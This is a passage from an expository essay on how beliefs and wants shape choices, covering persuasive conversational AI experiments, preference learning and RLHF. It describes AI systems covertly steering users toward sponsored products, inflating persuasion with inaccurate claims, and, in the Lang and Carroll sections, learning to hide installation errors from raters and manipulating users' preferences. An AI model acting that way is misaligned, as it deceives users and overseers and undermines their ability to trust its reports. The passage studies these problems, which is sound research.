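The study also contains no direct evidence about beliefs. The researchers did not know which mothers had used formula or what they had expected from it, so they estimated the effect of formula being on sale, regardless of why people bought it. Some mothers use it because they work away from home, have too little milk or have HIV. Deaths rose most clearly among infants of less educated mothers, who may have misunderstood the instructions but were probably also poorer. Nutrition International's *The Global Cost of Not Breastfeeding* (2026) suggests that families who find formula unaffordable may be buying less than the recommended amount or replacing some of it with other foods or liquids. A mother who does this may already know the risk, in which case a campaign that only corrected beliefs would not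 help her.

### A false belief about a vaccine

Activists can also spread false beliefs. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a paper in the *Lancet*, based on 12 children, that suggested a possible link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Wakefield recommended separate vaccines instead, and newspapers and some parents' groups repeated his warning. Large studies later found no link, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by the age of two fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04.

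Official uptake figures do not include parents' beliefs, but so many parents are very unlikely to have stopped caring about their children's health. Some paid private clinics for a separate measles vaccine, which they would hardly have done if they no longer wanted protection from measles. They wanted the same thing as other parents but disagreed about how to get it safely.

A false belief in even a very small risk can change this choice. Suppose so many parents vaccinate their children that an unvaccinated child has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm from measles. A mother who wrongly thinks the vaccine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing equally serious harm will refuse it if she considers only her own child. She would be more likely to accept it if she also considered babies too young for the vaccine, whom her child might infect. As more parents refuse, measles spreads more easily,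 and parents who do not notice put their children in greater danger by refusing.

### Judging a campaign by its claims and methods

Activists can exaggerate harms even when their cause is good. Derrick Jelliffe, a public health researcher and prominent critic of the formula companies, attributed 10 million infant deaths a year to formula, which was probably at least ten times too high. Officials at the US aid agency and UNICEF gave figures of about 1 million. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues estimated a total close to 10 million for Nestlé formula, but over 55 years, and Nestlé had about 40 per cent of the market when Jelliffe made his claim.

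Jelliffe may have been sincere, but suppose an activist knowingly multiplies the deaths by ten to persuade people to join a boycott. Those who would have joined anyway did not need the exaggeration. The others are giving up something they would have kept if they had known the facts, so the activist has overridden their wants just as a dishonest advertiser would. He may think the lives he saves justify this, and in an extreme case he may be right. But he should then defend it as a deception that did some good, and he can't cite the number of people who joined as evidence of how much the public cares.

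Activists can mislead people even when every statement they make is true. A saleswoman in a nurse's uniform could give a mother accurate information about formula and still mislead her, because the mother would take it for impartial medical advice. Activists who present themselves as independent experts mislead people in the same way. And as the Hong Kong students' guesses showed, a true figure can make people's expectations less accurate if they take it as the answer to a different question. An honest organiser who reports how many people plan to march should add that many of them probably won't.

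A speaker can mislead her listeners without being to blame. A mother who told a friend in good faith that the MMR vaccine causes autism was not lying, but if the friend believed her and refused the vaccine, the friend's child was no better protected than if the mother had lied.

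## What persuasive AI systems can change

An activist who wants to persuade Leila to join a boycott has to know the answers to her objections and be there when she raises them. A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT can reply to each objection in seconds, supply facts (or statements that sound like facts) for as long as she keeps asking, and tailor its replies to what she has told it about herself. It can hold millions of such conversations at once, and each costs very little. Before such systems, salesmen could answer a person's objections and newspapers could reach millions of people, but nobody could do both at once.

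Researchers have tested how much persuasive AI systems can change people's attitudes and choices. They have rarely checked whether people came to want something different (a change in U) or only to expect something different (a change in f-hat). Most of their results therefore concern V, the ranking of activities, and don't show how much of the change came from each.

### Why more claims persuade more people

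*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 language models. For each conversation, the researchers told the model to argue for one of 707 positions on subjects such as housing and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

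| Change to the system | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Producing at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
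| Tailoring the argument to the person's details and opinions | 0.4 |

Tailoring made surprisingly little difference, but conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This may be because even an untailored system can reply to a person's objections, though a conversation can also include many more claims.

The number of claims seems to matter a great deal. Across different styles of argument, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the AI system to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

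The most persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the figure fell to 62 per cent when the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the system made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. In the average conversation it made 5.6, of which 16 per cent, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

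The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in attitude.

### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue for best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

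| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral conversation, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

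The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the systems, without these limits, wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the change due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The change due to human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

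Both sets of experiments measured attitudes towards policies. Someone who has become keener on a rent cap may now expect it to lower rents, or may now care more about tenants. The importance of factual claims suggests that changed expectations played a large part, but as with the photograph of the sick worker, a fact can also make people care more. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. People who do this would support the policy without having learned much about what it does.

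### From opinions to actions

In another experiment, the same team let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. On average, people gave 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser than after a neutral conversation, and 21 pence more after talking to the AI. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

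The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an attempt to change o-hat, the donor's belief about what her money brings to others. But they did not measure that belief. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven influences the researchers asked about, including how much it moved them emotionally and how much it helped them plan to give, so the ratings do not identify a cause.

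Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on causes such as protecting trees and ending suffering for mother pigs. In their larger experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue ranked among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but last for signatures, adding 16.2 points. A system free to combine all the strategies added 23.7 points.

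Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already had. This makes sense if a supporter's decision to sign depends less on B, the value she puts on success, than on whether she expects her signature to matter and what she gets from taking part. Her decision may also depend on being asked. Every persuasive system asked for a signature, and no group talked to a system that asked without arguing, so we can't tell how much the arguments added to the effect of asking.

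### Choosing a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied what people choose for themselves. They asked 2,012 readers of eBooks in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five AI systems. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
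|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| AI told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Only 22.3 per cent of the people whose AI openly pushed sponsored books said they had noticed any bias, and the label made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they can't have been better on average than the others.

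The systems seldom invented facts. They wrote at length about the sponsored books and gave the others brief, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Conversations in which they criticized the alternatives most were especially likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. This looks like a change in f-hat, since a reader who hears that a thriller starts slowly will expect less excitement from it, however much she likes excitement.

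Everyone could then swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI had produced real conviction, which may be too strong a conclusion. Suppose a reader values one novel at $1.40 and a sponsored one at 90 cents. If the AI convinces her that the first is worth only 70 cents, she will choose the sponsored novel and then take the dollar. If it instead convinces her that the sponsored one is worth $1.60, she will choose it and keep it. A mixture of such cases could leave the share who keep their book unchanged, as could readers who thought the two novels about equally good and needed little persuading to switch.

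Keeping the book also shows only that a reader still expected to enjoy it, not that she would. Once the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that an AI had tried to persuade. The experiment covered one session, and nobody checked later whether people liked the books they had chosen.

Few studies of AI persuasion seem to separate beliefs from wants, and none of those described here does. A researcher could separate the two by asking readers, before and after the conversation, how exciting they expect each book to be and how much they care about excitement. Giving them accurate reviews afterwards would test this further, as a reliable report on the shirts would for Leila.

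### Why persuasive arguments are hard to find

If all the relevant facts are public, it is puzzling that anyone needs a persuader to put them together. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers an explanation from computer science. A persuader has a set of facts and wants a listener to put the probability of some claim E at p or more. The problem is to find a selection of facts, R, such that

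π(E | R) ≥ p

where π(E | R) is the probability of E for someone who has heard the facts in R.

Suppose one of eight people in an office stole some money. Each is equally likely to be the thief, and two are accountants. A lawyer wants to convince a jury that the thief was an accountant, which has a probability of one in four. The thief was left-handed, which fits one accountant and three other people, so the probability is still one in four. The thief also had a key, which fits the same accountant and the three people who are neither accountants nor left-handed, so this fact alone would also leave the probability at one in four. Only that accountant fits both facts, so together they raise the probability to one.

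A lawyer who tested each fact separately would have thrown both away. She may have to try combinations to be sure of finding the best case, and 20 facts allow over a million selections, while 40 allow over a trillion. The jury has a much easier job, because it only needs to work out what follows from the facts it is given. Wojtowicz proves that the lawyer's problem is "NP-complete", which means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but no method can always find one quickly unless a widely held conjecture in mathematics is false.

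This may help explain why lawyers and campaigners have been so expensive, and why a machine that searches cheaply could matter. A system that writes 12 replies and sends the most promising one is doing a crude search. But the theorem concerns the worst case, which may be too hard for an AI as well as for a lawyer. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. If the facts are separate measurements of the same quantity, for instance, the persuader can report just the high ones.

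The jury can easily check what follows from the facts it hears, but it can't tell which facts the lawyer left out or whether she invented any. In the debating experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

### When one system advises a whole population

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). When so many people consult the same system, its mistakes can do more damage than those of an equally fallible friend. Suppose nine colleagues each ask a different friend a yes-or-no question, and each friend has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the colleagues go with the majority answer, they will be right 90 per cent of the time. If they instead all ask an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the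 time, each gets better advice, but they all get the same answer, so the group is right only 80 per cent of the time.

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when people learn both from such a system and from one another. Diners decide in turn whether to visit a new restaurant, which is either good or bad. Each gets a private recommendation and sees what earlier diners did. A planner decides how accurate each recommendation will be, and incurs a penalty for changing the accuracy from its usual level. An altruistic planner wants people to visit only if the restaurant is good, while a biased planner, perhaps paid by the restaurant, wants them to visit whether or not it is.

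Suppose everyone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the restaurant is good. If recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time, a diner will follow hers. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, even an unfavourable one leaves her thinking the restaurant is probably good:

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.55

She will therefore go whatever the recommendation. The next diner learns nothing from her visit, so he will go too if his recommendation is equally poor, and the same is true of each diner after him.

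| Accuracy of the recommendation | Chance she goes, if people think the restaurant is 60% likely to be good | Chance she goes, if they think it is 40% likely | Chance she chooses correctly, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 54% | 46% | 70% |

An altruistic planner prefers the more accurate recommendations in both cases, if they don't cost too much. A biased planner prefers them only when the public is sceptical, because he does better with vague recommendations once the public leans towards what he wants. Arghal and colleagues prove that a biased planner will sometimes make recommendations vague deliberately, even though in their model he can't lie, knows no more than the diners do, and can't hide how accurate the recommendations are.

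Simulations with language models as both planner and diners broadly followed the theory, with some important differences, but no people took part. The diners' wants stay fixed in the model, so everything the planner achieves comes through the diners' beliefs.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy (The Decoder, *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*). By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (Reuters, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*).

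OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence the answers, and that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate. Ads appear below the response, and only on the Free and Go plans. *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. During the test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats.

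In older online advertising, companies had to infer people's interests from their behaviour. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) gives the example of the American retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant from their purchases. A person talking to an assistant may say that she is pregnant, what she is worried about, and what she thinks would help. A company that can read this knows something about her f-hat as well as her wants.

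If OpenAI keeps its promise, the closest comparison in the book experiment is the AI that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. That AI had no significant effect compared with the search page. An assistant that argued for the advertiser's product would be much more like the one that persuaded 61 per cent of people, and a label would probably do little to protect users. Keeping the ads out of the answers therefore matters most.

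That may become harder to judge. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. In October, it said it was exploring ways for businesses to reach people "in more native ways", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A user who knows she is talking to a shop's own agent can allow for its bias, as she would with a salesman. But the readers in the book experiment who had a warning and a label mostly failed to do so.

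### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities could help people who are mistaken about how to get what they want. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted for the two months they followed people. This matters for choices because someone who believes that doctors are hiding the dangers of a vaccine will misjudge what it would do for her child. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that AI can convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

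Marta could benefit from such a conversation if the assistant had her firm's full records and suggested looking at each department separately. An assistant with only the company-wide figures might explain them so fluently that she became more confident in her mistaken belief.

In the debating experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether these conversations leave people better informed will therefore depend mostly on how companies build and instruct the systems, and on what the conversations replace. For example, an assistant that is right 80% of the time would be an improvement if people used it instead of relying on rumours, but not if they used it instead of seeing a good doctor.

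### Outside the experiments

Researchers paid people to take part in these conversations, and nobody argued the other side. A voter at home can close the chat, and will probably hear from opponents before she votes. If a conversation changes attitudes by 14 points but only one person in fifty would agree to have it, the average change across the population is less than 0.3 points, before any of it fades or the other side replies.

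If both sides use equally good systems, their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems would still have power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. People might also come to distrust arguments they know an AI has written, though so far studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive.

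An effect that fades can still matter if a person makes her decision before it does. Someone who signs a petition or resigns from her job an hour after the conversation may not be able to undo that when her old opinion returns. Repeated conversations might also keep an effect going, but the experiments on attitudes have not tested this.

The assistant can get people's attention more easily when they come to it for advice. A reader who asks which books to buy has already decided to listen, and may not consult anyone else. If she dislikes the books it recommends, she can soon stop trusting it, but a teenager who asks whether to stay in school can't check the advice that quickly.

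## AI systems that infer wants from choices they have influenced

Many systems that advise people also learn from what those people then choose. If the advice has changed what people expect, their choices reflect the advice as well as their wants, and the system can record the effect of the advice as a want.

Online services usually learn what people like from behaviour, such as what they listen to, or from ratings, such as likes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that many services have dropped ratings because behaviour better predicts what people will do next. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict clicks, which depend on V, but not if it is to find out what people want.

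Developers of chatbots often use comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and a program gives each answer a score so that

chance of picking the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

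*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each result is, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This function corresponds to U, so the program also needs an assumption about how people get from wants to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. A program that assumes this of a bad chess player may infer that he is trying to lose.

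### How a false claim becomes a recorded want

Suppose 100 people use an app that offers them a breathing exercise or an audiobook each evening. The exercise adds 20 minutes of sleep. The users know this, and 40 of them choose the exercise. Then the app's assistant starts telling them that the exercise adds an hour, and 70 choose it.

The app's program gives the exercise a score, compared with the audiobook, of

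w × (extra sleep ÷ 20 minutes) − 1.03

where w is the value of 20 minutes' sleep and 1.03 is what users give up by missing the audiobook. If w is 0.63, the score is −0.40 for people who expect 20 minutes and 0.86 for people who expect an hour. The formula for comparisons turns these scores into 40 and 70 per cent, so the false belief explains the whole change.

But the developers assumed that users know what the exercise does, so the program still uses 20 minutes. If it also keeps the 1.03 from earlier data, it can match the new choices only by raising w to 1.89, three times the true value. The app now promotes the exercise to the top of the screen. If another 10 people choose it because it comes first, the program raises w again, to nearly four times the true value. Nobody's wants have changed, but the developers see a growing demand for sleep and think they are meeting it.

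The mistake can also distort predictions about other products. Suppose the app could also lock people's phones at nine o'clock (option C), which adds 40 minutes of sleep but reduces enjoyment by 2.5. Users who understood this would give it a score of −1.24 compared with the audiobook, and 22 in 100 would choose it. With w at 1.89, the program gives it a score of 1.28 and predicts that 78 in 100 will choose it.

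The developers could find the error by looking at something other than how many people choose the exercise. The table compares what they would see in two cases: if the assistant had changed only people's beliefs, and if it had made people care three times as much about sleep. It leaves out the effect of the exercise's position on the screen.

| Observation | Only beliefs changed | Only wants changed |
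|---|---|---|
| Users who choose the exercise again next month | 70 | 70 |
| Extra sleep that users say they expect from it | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Users who choose it after learning that it adds 20 minutes | 40 | 70 |
| Users who choose the phone lock, knowing its effects | 22 | 78 |

Withholding the claim from a random half of users would show that it had raised demand, but not whether it had done so through beliefs or wants. Waiting for users to find out for themselves might take a long time, because sleep varies from night to night. (As may have happened with Claritin, believing the claim could also make it partly true.)

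### Why more behaviour does not solve the problem

The program went wrong because it assumed that people's beliefs were correct. Without that assumption, it would have to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program cannot do this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

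One of their examples is a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks Bob is unlikely to have both tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and she takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposites.

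Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her beliefs, along with her biases, forgetfulness and anything else that affects how well she pursues her goals. Even a program that knew what she would do in every possible situation, π, would know only that

p(R) = π

For any reward function R, some planner produces π, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Marta might want to be poor and friendless but have a planner that makes her behave as she does. The earlier argument about U and f-hat required people to choose what seemed best to them, but this one does not.

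Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. To test whether this would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- She wants nothing, and behaves as she does anyway.
- In every situation, she wants to do exactly what she does.
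- In every situation, she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Each of these absurd explanations is little longer than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to be able to produce. A believable explanation also has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that includes many such details will probably be longer than the absurd ones.

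That last step is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a believable explanation, but the case against relying on simplicity does not depend on it. We can reverse both parts of any believable explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is as bad at getting what she wants as we thought she was good at it. The new explanation fits her behaviour equally well and is hardly any longer, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

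Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonably sensible behaviour. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants or when she is being irrational. For example, most of us assume that a man who burns his hand on a stove did not mean to, which we could not have learned just by watching people burn their hands.

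### Assumptions that make wants easier to infer

A programmer can build mistakes into the model of how a person chooses. Owain Evans and his colleagues, for instance, wrote programs that infer a person's goals while allowing for the possibility that she plans only a short way ahead or gives too much weight to the present. Suppose a woman says she doesn't want a doughnut tomorrow, then eats one the next day. A program that ignores such mistakes may infer that she wants doughnuts, while one that allows for them may infer a moment of weakness. But she may just have changed her mind. Psychologists can measure how often people go back on what they said, but to call this a bias they have to decide whether the earlier statement or the later action reflects what people want.

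In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone could write down a full model of human bias. They also note that learning people's biases and goals together has proved hard for programs, even under favourable assumptions.

Another approach is to observe what people choose when they know the facts. If Alice could see Bob's cards and called with the winning hand, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would be assuming that she understands the cards and wants the same thing as before, but this is much easier to accept than assuming that her guesses about hidden cards are always right. The phone lock would provide the same kind of evidence about the app's users.

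A program can also treat beliefs as a separate unknown. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use people's behaviour to infer how those people think the world works. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) instead use comparisons between short clips of behaviour that show some of the results as well as the actions.

In the paper's main example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, so each step carries a small penalty. The person compares two clips. In the first, the robot takes one step to the left, and in the second, it takes two steps along a different route. A person who thinks that the left leads to a dead end prefers the second clip. Someone else prefers the first because she wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A program that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that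 she saw something valuable on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip a score of

(rewards shown in the clip) + V(place where the clip ends)

where V, in their notation, is how well the person expects things to go from that place. Suppose each step costs 1, and both people expect 6 from the place where the longer clip ends. If the mistaken woman expects 9 from the left-hand square, she scores the clips at 8 and 4. If the other person expects only 3 from that square, he scores them at 2 and 4. They choose differently, but the cost of a step is the same for both. To find that cost, the program can use clips that end in the same place, because whatever a person expects from there adds the same amount to both scores.

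They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program found the same goal for both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when they ended in the same place.

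Inferring what real people want would be harder, since the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes. The method also depends on people being able to see from a clip whether they are getting what they want. A list of actions alone, as used in inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this information. The app's developers could apply the idea by showing users records of two nights and asking which they would rather have had. One record would show the exercise and seven hours' sleep, and the other the audiobook and six hours and forty minutes. The answers would depend on how much users value sleep, regardless of what the assistant had told them about the exercise.

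Even well-informed people may not have a definite answer to give. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people with conflicting priorities, such as someone who must decide whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers. If she has to pick one, she may answer arbitrarily, and a program could learn the wrong thing from her answer. In their simulations, the program needed considerably fewer questions when people could say they were undecided. They also show that single comparisons can miss a want about the overall pattern of decisions, such as a wish that harm should not fall mainly on one group. These problems come from the wants themselves, so correcting people's beliefs would not remove them.

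### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI system's work often can't see everything it did. A ChatGPT user, for example, may rate an answer without seeing the web pages the system used to write it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a system in such cases.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message on the screen or hide it. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If she sees the error, she rates the work at −5. If she sees no error, she might think there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant left her computer alone and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. She then rates the work at

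0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

An AI assistant tries twice to install software for a user. Both attempts fail, but the assistant hides the error in one of them, and the user prefers that one. Training on her ratings therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though she wants working software throughout. The training rewards whatever looks good to her, given what she believes about the things she can't see.

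Lang and colleagues prove that if such training doesn't produce the best possible system, the system it does produce will have at least one of two faults. It may make its work look better than it is, which they call "deceptive inflation", or give up some real value to make a good impression, which they call "overjustification". The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It also assumes that people's ratings follow their beliefs more consistently than they really do, so actual systems could be worse.

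Developers who knew what the user believed could correct for it, but not always completely. For example, a rating of −1 fits both a user who values a failure at −5 and an untouched computer at 0, and a user who values both at −1. In this case, the developers could tell which values she holds from her rating of the visible error. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases no number of comparisons is enough, and that the remaining uncertainty may be large enough to lead to very bad decisions. In practice, the developers would also have to find out what she believed, perhaps by asking her how often she thinks the assistant hides failures.

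### When the system can change how people judge it

The app's program made wrong inferences about wants that stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues consider systems that can change a person's reward function, which is the ratings she would give to what the system does. They let these ratings depend on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. If the system makes this choice once a day for three days, which policy scores higher depends on when Bob gives the ratings.

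| Ratings that count | Total if it shows them every day | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |

A system that maximised Bob's daily ratings would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have hated the idea beforehand. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement resemble this case, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF for chatbots is closer to using Bob's final ratings, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

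Relying on Bob's initial ratings, which seems safer, will still keep him seeing conspiracy theories if he already believes them when the system learns those ratings. If he later loses interest, the system will try to revive it. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though it made him miserable.

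Making the system more short-sighted helps only in some cases. A system that plans only two days ahead would leave Bob alone, because that would score 20 on his daily ratings and showing him the theories would score 0. But a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose misleading headlines, because users lose trust in it only later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system. The most cautious lets it act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. This protects Bob. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started, she is glad of the nudges. Her ratings are exactly the same as Bob's, so the cautious system doesn't nudge her. Many people would want it to help Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the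 ratings can do both. All eight aims either allow some influence that people may not want or risk making the system too cautious to be of much use. The examples are simple and invented, so they show that each aim can fail but not how often.

Even with a perfectly accurate model of a person's wants, a system could still have a reason to steer her. Suppose her own choices give her 60 per cent of the satisfaction she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system built to maximise the satisfaction of her wants would do better by taking control of her choices. They acknowledge that their model does not yet include the value of making one's own decisions.

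Separating beliefs from wants might remove part of the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues say it would be strange to treat a change in someone's beliefs about the world as a change in her reward function. They suggest that a system could instead aim for what she would rate highly if her beliefs were correct. The app would then gain nothing by exaggerating the exercise's benefits, because the exaggeration doesn't improve anyone's sleep. This approach might also settle Bob's case. If he values conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, he would rate them badly in either state if his beliefs were correct. It might not settle Diana's case, because she may know all the facts about exercise both before and after she starts.

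To use this standard, developers would need to know which beliefs are correct. They would also have to separate beliefs from moods, habits and wants, which Carroll and colleagues consider very hard. In the app's case, developers could at least measure how much longer people sleep after the exercise.

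## Which of a person's preferences should count

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how to judge whether a choice serves the person who makes it. Developers who want a system to aim for what people would want if their beliefs were correct have taken a side in that dispute. Marta, for example, took extra hours that did nothing to protect her job. Someone who wanted to help her could go by what she chose, by what she would have chosen with correct beliefs, or only by the choices she made without an obvious mistake. They could also ignore her choices and measure her satisfaction.

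### Going by what people choose

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that buyers should decide what the economy produces and that nobody should overrule them. McFadden's *The New Science of Pleasure* (2013) quotes the economist Frank Taussig, who admitted in 1912 that people sometimes buy foolish or harmful things, but held that "we must accept the consumer as the final judge". A buyer usually knows more than outsiders do about what she wants. Thoma (2020) counts this humility about other people's interests among the attractions of traditional welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether people are better off.

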